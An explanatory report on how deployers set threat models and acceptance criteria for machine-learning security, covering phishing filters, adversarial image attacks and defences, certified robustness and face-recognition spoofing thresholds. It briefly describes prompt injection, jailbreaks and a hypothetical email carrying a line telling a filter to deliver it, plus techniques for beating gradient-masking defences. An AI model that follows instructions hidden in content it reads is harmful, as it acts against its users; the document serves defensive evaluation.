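# Deciding when a machine-learning system is secure enough to deploy

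## Threat models, acceptance criteria and the difficulty of measuring security

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use them to spot fraud, airports use them to match faces to passports, and chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text. Learning from examples exposes these systems to attacks that ordinary software does not face. An attacker can tamper with the examples, craft an input that the system misjudges, or query it repeatedly to extract what it learned. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that researchers and attackers have shown these attacks to work under real-world conditions, and that the attacks are growing more sophisticated.

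No known defence stops every attack on a machine-learning system. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) concedes in its *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) that nobody can ever assure complete security against adversaries whose techniques keep changing. The deployer therefore has to choose which attacks the system must withstand, how well, and what evidence will count. These choices are recorded in a threat model and acceptance criteria. A threat model is a written account of what needs protection, from whom, and which attacks the deployer has excluded. An acceptance criterion is a condition, fixed in advance, that the system must meet before it goes into use. Somebody also has to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the security measures are in place.

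In this hypothetical example, with invented figures, a hospital wants to filter its staff's email for phishing, meaning messages that trick people into handing over their passwords. The filter is a language model that reads each incoming message and either delivers it or holds it back.

### The four questions

Threat modelling is older than the current wave of AI. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by fifteen practitioners, describes it in *What is threat modeling?* as studying a representation of a system, such as a diagram, to highlight concerns about security and privacy. The manifesto reduces the work to four questions, which the hospital could answer roughly as follows.

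- "What are we working on?" A filter between the internet and 3,000 inboxes, trained on messages that staff have reported as phishing.
- "What can go wrong?" A phishing message gets through, or the filter holds back an urgent laboratory result.
- "What are we going to do about it?" Test the filter against reworded messages, let staff release mail it has held, and require a second login step so that a stolen password is worth less.
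- "Did we do a good enough job?" Here the hospital has no ready answer.

Adam Shostack, who worked out the questions between 2006 and 2014, originally ended with "Did we do a good job?" At first he meant this as a fairly mechanical check that the team had a diagram, had found threats and had fixed them. Shostack (2024) explains in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* that his colleagues on the Manifesto added "enough" with beginners in mind, so that a team could judge its work without an arbitrary measure of "good". The drawback, in his view, is that "good enough" is itself hard to assess. Another writer on threat modelling dropped the question from the basic structure, arguing that teams can deal with it elsewhere. Shostack replied on the Shostack + Friends Blog that in practice teams often give looking back too little attention. The question matters most when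 deciding whether to deploy a system, because a team can answer the other three thoroughly and still have a system too weak to use.

Security engineers have long used a checklist called STRIDE to identify what can go wrong in a system. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created it in 1999, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying what one did), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). An engineer goes through a diagram of the system and considers whether any of the six could happen at each point. The method suits software that treats the same input the same way every time, but it fits a learned filter less well. For example, a phisher who rewords a message until it gets past the filter has not broken into anything or used any right that other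 senders lack. In the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), Shostack wrote that he would not generally expect analysts using STRIDE to discover this kind of attack without special training.

Microsoft had by then published a supplement for machine learning, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019). It tells reviewers to assume that someone has already tampered with the training data, and gives them questions to put to a product team. These include how the team would notice the tampering, whether it trains on data that users send in, whether the model returns raw confidence scores that an outsider could record, and what harm the team would suffer if somebody copied the model.

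Shostack welcomed the effort but questioned an example in a companion document. Microsoft had described an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray image so that the system reads a normal scan as abnormal, and had said that this needs no special privileges. Shostack sketched the system and pointed out that the attacker would need permission to write the altered image back into the clinic's store. The attack can be trivial or nearly impossible, depending on whether the attacker has that permission.

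### What goes into a threat model

A usable threat model specifies the asset, the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and resources, and what it excludes. In *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, Microsoft advises teams to start from the asset and warns that they often under-protect abstract assets such as users' trust.

For the hospital, the assets are staff passwords and the patient records they protect. The attacker's goal is to get one convincing message into one inbox. Anyone can send mail to the hospital, but an outsider cannot see the filter's verdict and has to infer it from whether somebody clicks. The attacker knows which product the hospital bought but has not seen its internal parameters. The attacker's resources are a few hundred messages a week and a rented language model to reword them. The hospital excludes malicious administrators and telephone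 fraud from its threat model. It should record these exclusions, because after an incident people may otherwise assume that the filter was supposed to cover them.

A threat model needs to specify a particular attacker because the feasibility of an attack varies so much from one attacker to the next. In *FRAME*, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) present a tool that scores the risk of different attacks on a given system. Its questionnaire covers one kind of attacker at a time, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider. They tried the tool on six applications, including an email security system.

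The attacks themselves come in a few main types:

- Evasion: the attacker alters an input so that a trained model misjudges it.
- Poisoning: the attacker tampers with training data so that the model learns something false or harmful.
- Model theft: the attacker copies a model, either by training an imitation on its answers or by stealing the file of learned parameters, its weights.
- Data extraction: the attacker recovers private training data, or facts about it, from the model.
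- Prompt injection: the attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads, and the model follows them against its user's interest.
- Misuse: a user gets a model to help with something harmful, often through a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the model's safeguards.

The hospital's filter faces most of these. A phisher can reword a message (evasion), send batches of harmless-looking mail hoping that staff will report it and skew the next round of training (poisoning), or include a line telling the filter to deliver the message (prompt injection). Misuse is hardly a concern, since the filter can only deliver or hold messages. If the hospital later lets staff use the same model to draft letters, misuse will become a concern and the threat model must cover it.

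### What goes into an acceptance criterion

The hospital has to fill in seven entries before a test could show that the requirement "The filter must be secure against phishing" has not been met.

| Part | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | An outsider who knows which filter the hospital uses and can reword each message up to 100 times |
| Measure | Attack success rate: the share of phishing messages of which at least one version reaches an inbox |
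| Threshold | Below 5% |
| Confidence | 95%, from tests by a hired red team (people who attack a system with its owner's permission) |
| Cost to legitimate users | A false-positive rate (the share of genuine mail that the filter wrongly holds) of at most 0.1% |
| Who decides | The hospital's chief executive, on the advice of its security staff and not of the vendor |
| What reopens the decision | A new version of the filter, a successful attack, a newly published method of attack, or the passing of a year |

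A bad filter can pass if any one of these is missing. Without the limit on genuine messages held back, a filter that delivers nothing would score best. Even at the hospital's 0.1% limit, the filter could hold back up to 20 genuine messages a day if 20,000 arrive.

The number of tries matters just as much. If each version of a message has a 1% chance of getting through, independently of the others, an attacker who sends 100 versions has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 1% figure to a hospital even if attackers there will send 100 versions.

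The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has proposed a procedure with most of the same parts for evaluating safeguards, the security measures that stop users from getting dangerous help from a model. *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions. Developers would then describe the safeguards, gather evidence, partly through outsiders, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and plan together are sufficient. These five steps include no threshold, a gap the institute and its collaborators address in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. They measure how much effort red-teamers need to get past the safeguards and use the result in a model of real-world risk. They also want developers to track risk continuously after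 release, for instance by rewarding people who report jailbreaks, so that they know when to reconsider the decision.

Official guidance does not set a threshold for acceptable risk. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend one because it depends too heavily on the application. The NCSC tells organisations to apply its principles in proportion to their appetite for risk. That is reasonable, since a hospital and a games company should have different thresholds, but it leaves the decision to system owners who may know little about attacks on machine learning. Shapira and colleagues consider this a gap in the existing guidance.

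A percentage can also mislead the person who has to accept it, because it doesn't show how many failures to expect. Microsoft notes that behaviour seen once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global service, and it treats residual risk in AI systems as something to expect and manage. The hospital is smaller, but if it receives 1,000 phishing messages a day, a filter that stops 99% of them still lets ten through.

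### Why no test can show that a system is secure

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no observation could justify calling a system secure. By this argument, even if the hospital ran the filter for a year and no phishing message got through, it could not conclude that the filter was secure.

One successful attack shows that a system does not avoid bad outcomes, but no observation can show that a system will avoid them in the future, because a year without incident is equally consistent with a breach that has yet to happen. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, mentions having used a password of six lower-case characters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That does not show that such passwords are safe, and no further number of years without incident could refute somebody who insists that an attacker will guess the password eventually.

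The paper also argues that the claim that a security measure is necessary cannot be refuted, because that would require showing a system that is secure without it, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. A new attack can justify adding a measure, but no evidence can show that a measure is unnecessary, so the list only grows. If the hospital adds a second filter, then a ban on attachments, then a delay on all outside mail, it can justify each addition with a plausible attack, and staff will bear the burden of all three.

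Comparing outcomes with and without a security measure does not always show whether it works. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience unless the ship sinks. If an attack harms one user in a million each year, Herley estimates that detecting a significant difference would take millions of users and several years.

Herley's partial remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference, so that the absence of a difference counts against it. One can also set explicit goals and check those. For example, a test can contradict the claim that a filter lets through fewer than 5% of messages from a given kind of attacker. An acceptance criterion sets a goal of this kind, but meeting it doesn't guarantee safety, because an attacker may step "outside" the model, as Herley puts it. A phisher could telephone the ward and get the password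 by asking for it, even though the filter has met its criterion.

These difficulties are arguably not unique to security. No number of safe flights proves that an aircraft will never crash, but regulators still certify aircraft because they accept a low failure rate rather than a guarantee, and testing can put limits on that rate. The hospital might hope to take the same approach.

### The rule of three

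The rule of three is the simplest way to bound an attack success rate when no attack has succeeded in testing. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After 300 independent attacks without a success, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 1%.

If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, all 300 fail with probability (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of *p* ≈ 0.00994, or just under 1%. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) If the true rate were 1% or more, 300 attempts would all fail less than one time in twenty. A single success among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. The hospital would need about 460 clean attempts for 99% confidence in the same 1% bound, and three million for 95% confidence in a bound of one in a million.

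Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were then reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. They warned that a complication that has not occurred in a series may still occur. Security researchers use the same reasoning. *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025) calculates how many failed attacks on a processor one must observe to conclude, with a chosen confidence, that the chance of success is below a chosen value.

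The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that the trials are independent draws from the same source as future cases. Surgery meets this assumption much better than security does. Say the vendor picks 300 messages at random from last year's phishing and the filter stops them all. The hospital may conclude that the filter would stop at least 99% of last year's phishing, but not that it would stop a message written next month with this filter in mind. Such an attacker tries variants until one works, then sends it to everybody, so the messages the hospital receives are not random draws from last year's phishing. The attacker's success rate may then be close to 100%, even though the vendor's figure is still correct.

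Adaptive attacks are designed with knowledge of the defence they face, and they can make a large difference. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), a trained attacker's median success rate rose from 4.2% early in training to 40.1% at the end, although the defending model was training too.

The trials can also fail to be independent because the messages are too similar. If all 300 come from the same phishing kit with the names changed, they are closer to one trial than to 300.

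The hospital's own criterion is better because it lets the red team reword each message up to 100 times and counts the whole effort as one attack. To support a threshold of 5%, the team needs about 60 such attacks without a success. The resulting bound still applies only to attackers who work as this red team did, so it does not cover a more skilful team or the same team with next year's tools. The hospital can calculate how many attacks it needs, but it has to base its choice of attacker on the threat model.

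### How much access attackers have in practice

There is some evidence that researchers assume attackers have more access to machine-learning systems than they typically do. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed people who build or run these systems and compared their answers about access with what published attacks require. They recruited unpaid respondents through social media, professional chat groups and personal contacts between April and July 2023. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions and received 271 responses, 201 of them complete.

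The gap is widest for evasion. Many academic attacks are white-box, so the attacker can both see inside the model and submit inputs to it. Only 4.1% of respondents, about eleven people, reported a system that gave outsiders both kinds of access. Without the requirement of access to the model, the share rose to 34.6%. The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, let outsiders only submit queries and see the answers. Another 25.1% of respondents reported that outsiders had no access.

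Poisoning shows a similar pattern. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 had the attacker alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other three had the attacker alter more. Among the respondents, 6.6% said the public could access their training data and 71.6% said outsiders could not. But about 17% of those who kept their data closed took more than half of it from public sources, where an attacker could tamper with it before they collected it.

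In eight of eleven papers on black-box evasion (attacks that use only a model's inputs and outputs), the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents reported a query limit in that range, while most systems allowed none, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. The 4.8% figure understates how many systems allow enough queries for these attacks, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system with no limit. Grosse and colleagues account for this in their discussion of model theft, and find that about 29% of respondents' systems allowed at least 100 queries.

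Researchers therefore often overestimate what an attacker can do, but all six types of attack in the survey were possible against some respondents' systems. The answers are self-reported and cover only the attack routes that practitioners know about. Three quarters of the respondents' companies were headquartered in Europe or North America, and the estimated margin of error was around six percentage points. People who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT were excluded, so the results provide little evidence about language models that read web pages or email, where any stranger can supply part of the input.

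An assumption that is rare in a survey may still hold for a particular deployer. Nearly half the respondents (48.1%) took a model from a third party and trained it further on their own data. The NCSC warns that if the original model is public, an attacker can develop attacks on a stand-in built from it and then use them against the target. If the hospital's filter began as a public model, its threat model should assume that the phisher has a copy of that model, even though the hospital has never shared its own version.

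## Image classifiers tested against small changes to the input

Most research on evasion has concerned image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, trace this interest to the early discovery that a small, usually invisible change to a correctly classified photograph could make a neural network give a different answer. Neural networks are the layered programs behind most modern image recognition. Researchers call an input designed to cause a mistake an adversarial example.

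### A limit on every pixel

Most of this work shares one threat model. The attacker may change every pixel of an ordinary image, but may not change any colour value by more than a small amount, ε. The attacker wins if the classifier gives any wrong answer. Researchers generally assume a white-box attacker who also knows the defence. The usual test images come from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as cats, ships and lorries. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The usual ε is 8/255, so each value can change by at most 8, about 3% of the range.

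Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under the worst permitted change. Nobody can calculate it directly for a large network. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and each can take up to 17 settings within the limit, so the number of permitted versions of a single image runs to nearly 3,800 digits. Researchers instead run an attack that searches for a version the classifier gets wrong, and count the images for which it finds none. A weak attack misses some of these versions, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

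The standard search uses the gradient, which measures how the network's error would change if each colour value changed slightly. The attacker shifts every value a little in the direction that increases the error, cuts any change larger than ε back to ε, and repeats.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training builds this search into the training of the network. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, set out the version that Aleksander Madry and colleagues developed. Ordinary training chooses the network's weights, θ, to make the average error on the training images as small as possible. Adversarial training solves a different problem:

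min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* of *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*) ], with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every *i*

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *δ* the attacker's list of changes, and *L* the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum represents the attacker's best changes against the current network, and the outer minimum represents the defender's choice of weights, given that the attacker will respond. In practice, the defender uses the search described above in place of the maximum, trains the network on the altered images the search finds, and then repeats the search against the updated weights.

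Adversarial training directly targets what the test measures, which helps explain why it has lasted. It is slow because every training step includes an attack, and it usually makes the network less accurate on unaltered images.

### Defences that passed their authors' tests

Researchers proposed many alternatives, and most of those that others examined closely failed. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed, without a proof, that their defences withstood white-box attackers. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues named obfuscated gradients. Images that fooled the classifier still existed within the limit on changes, but the attacker's search did not find them because the defence left it without a usable gradient. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the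 other partly. The remaining two defences were adversarial training, which produced a classifier that still labelled 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, and a variant of it.

Suppose a defence cleans each image before classifying it, and the cleaning involves rounding. Slightly changing a pixel then often has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and an attack that searches by following the gradient stalls. Because the cleaned image is almost the same as the original, Athalye and colleagues ran the whole defence forwards but calculated the gradient as if the cleaning step left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient was only approximate, but it was accurate enough for the attack to work.

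Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of the problem. One is that an attacker who cannot see inside the network does better than one who can. This should be impossible, because an attacker who can see inside could use the same methods. They cautioned that the signs might not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that other researchers had nevertheless begun to treat the absence of these signs as sufficient evidence that a defence was sound.

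Designers tested almost none of their new defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018, and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. They sent their results to the designers of each defence. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and one did not reply.

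Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, but they reported results for every one they picked. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of most to that of an undefended or baseline model. The original testers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without working out what would beat the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced and used only well-known tools.

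One of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image then make the output change abruptly, so gradient-based attacks have no useful gradient to follow. Attacks that do not need gradients overcame this obstacle.

A deployer who reads that a vendor "tested against adaptive attacks" should ask who designed the attacks and how long they spent on this particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate the design of such attacks, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences they studied. In 2025, adaptive attacks also beat defences for language models.

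### Where the leaderboard stands

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues count more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness and note that it is often unclear which methods work. They built a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that needs no tuning. Because a standard test cannot adapt to each defence, they accept only models that have usable gradients, do not behave randomly and do not run an optimisation loop when they classify. They also welcome adaptive attacks from outsiders, and the leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated for each model.

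The figures below come from the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, as it stood in April 2026.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0% |
| Madry and colleagues' adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 79.28% | 7.40% |
| Highest-ranked model (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The top score rose by almost 30 percentage points in six years and has not changed since. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the 2024 model first, and *VanillaBench* (July 2026) counts 98 robust models in this category, none published after 2024.

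Even here, a standard test can overstate a model's robustness. The second-ranked entry, which adds a component to the leading model, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record. An adaptive attack lowered its score to 73.10%, slightly below the leading model's.

A score of 73.71% is poor by the standards of an acceptance criterion. Under attack, the model gets 26% of images wrong, including about 21% of those it would otherwise get right. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the paper behind the leading model, suggests that the test itself accounts for some of the shortfall. The study used 300 million synthetic images and examined how robustness grows with computing power, data and model size. It found that accuracy levels off below 100%. People who were shown the attacked images that the model got wrong misclassified many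 of them too. A change of 8 steps per value can evidently damage such small pictures so much that the original label is no longer a fair answer. More computing power will still raise the score, but perfect robustness at this ε may not be a meaningful goal.

### Proving that the answer cannot change

Randomised smoothing replaces the search for attacks with a proof. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard guarantee in 2019. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to every colour value of each copy, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. (Noise also underlies the privacy guarantees that some developers attach to their training data.)

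Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Let *pA* be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and *pB* the probability that it gets the runner-up. The winner cannot change as long as the attacker moves the image by less than

*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 0.5 into 0 and 0.9 into about 1.28.

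The proof uses the overlap between two distributions of noisy copies. If the attacker shifts the image by a distance *d*, its noisy copies also shift by *d*, and most of the new distribution still overlaps the old one. Whatever the underlying network does, the winning class's share cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − *d*/*σ*), and the runner-up's cannot rise above Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pB*) + *d*/*σ*). The two bounds are equal when *d* equals *R*.

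For *σ* = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, the formula gives a distance of 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. At that distance, the winning class's guaranteed share has dropped from 90% to 50%.

The distance is measured in a straight line, as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. Within a distance of 0.64, an attacker who changed only one colour value could move it by 163 of its 255 steps. If the change is spread evenly over all the values, the same distance allows only about 3 steps per value in a CIFAR-10 image, and less than half a step in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Moving every value in a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8 steps covers a distance of 1.74, so this certificate does not cover the attacks on the leaderboard. With the same noise, covering them would require a *pA* of about 99.975%.

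The defender has to estimate *pA* by sampling. The rule of three applies here because the defender draws the noise, so the trials are independent. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, *pA* is above about 99.7% with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.37. This requires 1,000 classifications for one answer, and noise heavy enough to hide much of the picture.

Within its radius, the proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, which red-teaming cannot do. It shows only that the classifier's answer stays the same, not that the answer is correct. An attacker who rotates the image or covers part of it usually changes it by far more than the radius, so the proof does not apply. Herley's warning about attackers who step outside the threat model therefore applies to proofs as well as tests.

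Other kinds of proof can also have drawbacks. One model in the RobustBench table has a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. But the model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

### Whether real attackers make tiny changes

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream a boxing match need to get past a copyright filter, but their viewers will tolerate cropping or a thick border. Spammers create their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can hold anything up to its camera.

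Papers on small changes to the input often cite an altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a vandal could knock the sign over or put a bag over it without knowing anything about machine learning. A car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them down.

They also object to how the threat model measures similarity. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, but it usually exceeds the allowed limit because it changes many colour values by a large amount. They tested a defence for handwritten digits that nobody had broken within the standard limit. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they altered only the background, leaving each digit legible. Drawing a random line across the image also defeated the defence, typically within six tries and without any access to the network.

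In the simplest attack in the paper, the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the classifier makes a mistake. Many defences raise the error rate on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier, and Gilmer and colleagues argue that one should assume such a defence makes the system less secure. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed. He argued that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. He proposed weighting accuracy with and without an attacker by how often attackers are likely to appear. In one such comparison, a robust model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

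Malware provides some evidence of what attackers do in practice. AI Village's essay *The Spherical Cow of ML Security* reports that after a well-known paper on malware detectors appeared, malware authors began padding their files with harmless components and compressing them to hide the contents. The essay says that samples built with academic attack methods probably exist but are rare because the manual tricks are much easier. This is one practitioner's judgement, and a subtle attack that succeeded might have gone undetected.

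### When a robust model is worth its cost

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society) gives companies a rule for deciding whether a robust model is worth its lower accuracy. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy *A*, a fraction *p* of its inputs are attacks, and a robust model is less accurate by *z*. The paper assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model handles attacked inputs as well as any others. If all errors cost the company the same amount, the two models break even when *z* = *A* × *p*. For an ordinary model with 95% accuracy facing attacks on 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, before counting the cost of training it.

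Applying the same reasoning to the leaderboard gives a less one-sided result than the paper's title suggests. The leading robust model is 1.1 points less accurate than the undefended network in the table. Although it misclassifies 26% of attacked images, it makes fewer errors overall once attacks exceed about 1.5% of inputs. This comparison favors the robust model, which is much larger and was trained on far more data. Against an undefended model with 99% accuracy, the break-even point would be nearly 7%.

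The cost of an error can matter more than either figure. In an example from Raff and colleagues, a bank approves a bad loan. An honest borrower may repay some of it, while a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. If an attacker's success costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the 1.5% falls to about one input in 6,700.

They recommend that most companies look first at measures outside the model, such as requiring a credit card or a registered account before answering queries, checking a random sample of predictions by hand, or retraining often enough that an attack soon stops working. They regard white-box evasion as impractical against a typical company, since an attacker who has already stolen the model usually has easier ways to do harm. This fits Grosse and colleagues' survey, in which few systems gave outsiders that much access.

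Raff and colleagues see a need for robust models at governments, banks and companies that supply models to others, and in products that attackers can reverse-engineer at home. In one case they describe, researchers studied an antivirus program and found text that made it treat malicious files as harmless. Because anyone could buy the program, its maker could not restrict access, and a more robust model was one of the few remedies left.

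The weak point of the analysis is *p*, the likelihood of each type of attack, which Raff and colleagues assigned by judgement. They took most of their eight cases from a public list of incidents, which cannot include attacks that nobody noticed. They recommend auditing predictions partly because it would put an upper limit on *p*. They expect the balance to shift as companies fix their easier weaknesses, and want every company to include robustness in its long-term plan.

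### The case for a narrow problem

The usual reply to these criticisms is that a narrow, exact problem is the right place to learn whether defence is possible at all. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors intended the ε limit as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, hoping a solution would carry over to harder problems. In 2018 Goodfellow still defended such work as basic research that might later matter for security. Raff and colleagues also value it for what it shows about how models learn, but they do not expect it to make deployed systems safer.

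The history of broken defences supports the reply. Tramèr and colleagues could refute thirteen claims because each came with a limit on changes to the input and a figure for how well the defence worked within that limit. If the designers had promised only to stop "realistic" attacks, they could have dismissed each successful attack as unrealistic.

A classifier that fails when an attacker can change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range is also vulnerable to many attackers with fewer restrictions. For example, someone who can upload any image file to a website can upload one with these small changes, and can exploit the failure if they know enough about the classifier. The failure doesn't show that the classifier is vulnerable to someone who vandalizes a stop sign, because that person cannot adjust individual pixels.

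Gilmer and colleagues judged in 2018 that the best solutions to the ε problem did not seem to generalise to other threat models. In an example from Croce and colleagues that supports this judgement, an undefended network correctly classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, while three robust models correctly classified between 22.0% and 38.8%. However, adversarial training does improve average accuracy across all the kinds of corruption in the same collection.

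## Certifying face recognition against masks, photographs and injected video

A thief may be able to unlock a stolen phone by holding a photograph of its owner up to the camera. Engineers call this a presentation attack, and the fake can be a print, a picture or video on a screen, or a mask. Phone makers, an industry association and the US government have published pass marks for resisting such attacks. The most common pass mark allows a system to accept at most 7% of attempts.

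Two kinds of system have to meet these requirements. A phone compares the face in front of it with one its owner stored earlier. A remote identity check, such as a bank's when somebody opens an account online, compares a selfie with the photograph on a passport or driving licence. Each contains a matcher, which judges whether two images show the same person, and a detector, which judges whether a live person is in front of the camera. A good matcher offers little protection by itself, because it can accept a photograph of the owner.

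Makers used to report mainly how often a system mistook one person for another. Mohan (2018), in *Better Biometrics in Android P*, objected that this figure leaves out active attackers. It is measured on people who show the camera their own faces and don't try to deceive it. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association, gives the same warning in *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), its rules for certifying login and identity-checking technology.

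### Two kinds of error

The measures come from the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Biometric presentation attack detection* (current edition 2023). The main one is the attack accept rate, the share of attacks with one type of artefact that the whole system accepts. A type, or "species", covers all fakes made by the same method from different people's faces. Other measures, for the detector alone, are the share of attacks it passes as live and the share of genuine users it mistakes for attacks.

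ID R&D, a company that sells detectors, gives an example with 10,000 genuine attempts and 1,000 attacks. The detector wrongly rejects 420 of the genuine attempts and lets four attacks through. The matcher then rejects five more genuine attempts and one of the four attacks. The whole system therefore accepts 0.3% of attacks and rejects 4.25% of genuine attempts. A buyer who asked only about the matcher would be told an error rate of about 0.05% and wouldn't learn about nearly all of the false rejections.

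The 2023 edition added a measure that combines the two errors, which is 4.55% here. A system that rejected everybody would have an attack accept rate of 0% but a combined score of 100%.

The standard contains no pass marks, so others have to set them. Biometrics Security iTC (2023), a technical group that commented on draft US guidance, noted that the previous edition mainly defined measures and included little about how to run a test.

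### The thresholds now in force

FIDO has separate programmes for logging in on a device and for remote identity checks. Google sorts phones into three classes under Android's *Measure biometric unlock security*. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) apply to US government services, and many private companies follow them too.

| Scheme | Most attacks a system may accept | Most genuine users it may reject |
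|---|---|---|
| FIDO Alliance, device login, BioLevels 1 and 1+ | 15% for each type of artefact | 7% or 5%, depending on the level |
| FIDO Alliance, device login, BioLevels 2 and 2+ | 7% for each type | 7% or 5%, depending on the level |
| FIDO Alliance, remote identity check | 7% for each type and 4% overall | 7% or 5%, depending on the level and how the system reads the document |
| Android, Class 3 | 7% overall, 7% for simple types, 20% for harder types, 40% for any one type | 10% |
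| Android, Class 2 | 20% overall, 20% for simple types, 30% for harder types, 40% for any one type | 10% |
| Android, Class 1 | 30% overall, 30% for simple types, 40% for harder types, 40% for any one type | 10% |
| NIST, remote identity check | 7% | 1%, counting only the matcher's errors |
| NIST, login | 7%, as a recommendation | 5%, as a recommendation, counting only the matcher's errors |

For login, NIST requires face recognition to have a detector but only recommends the 7% figure. For remote identity checks, the figure is mandatory.

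The Android class of a face check determines what it can unlock. Apps can use a Class 3 check to release the cryptographic keys that protect a payment. They can use a Class 2 check, but not to release keys, and they cannot use a Class 1 check at all. All three classes can unlock the phone, but with Class 1 or 2 the owner must enter a PIN or password more often.

The 7% figure came from the performance of existing fingerprint sensors, not an estimate of losses. Mohan explained in 2018 that most of these sensors scored about 7%, which made it a reasonable starting standard for other methods, and that Google might lower it as sensors improved. Critics thought it too lenient from the start of the class system. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports the view that a detector should let through closer to 1% to be called strong.

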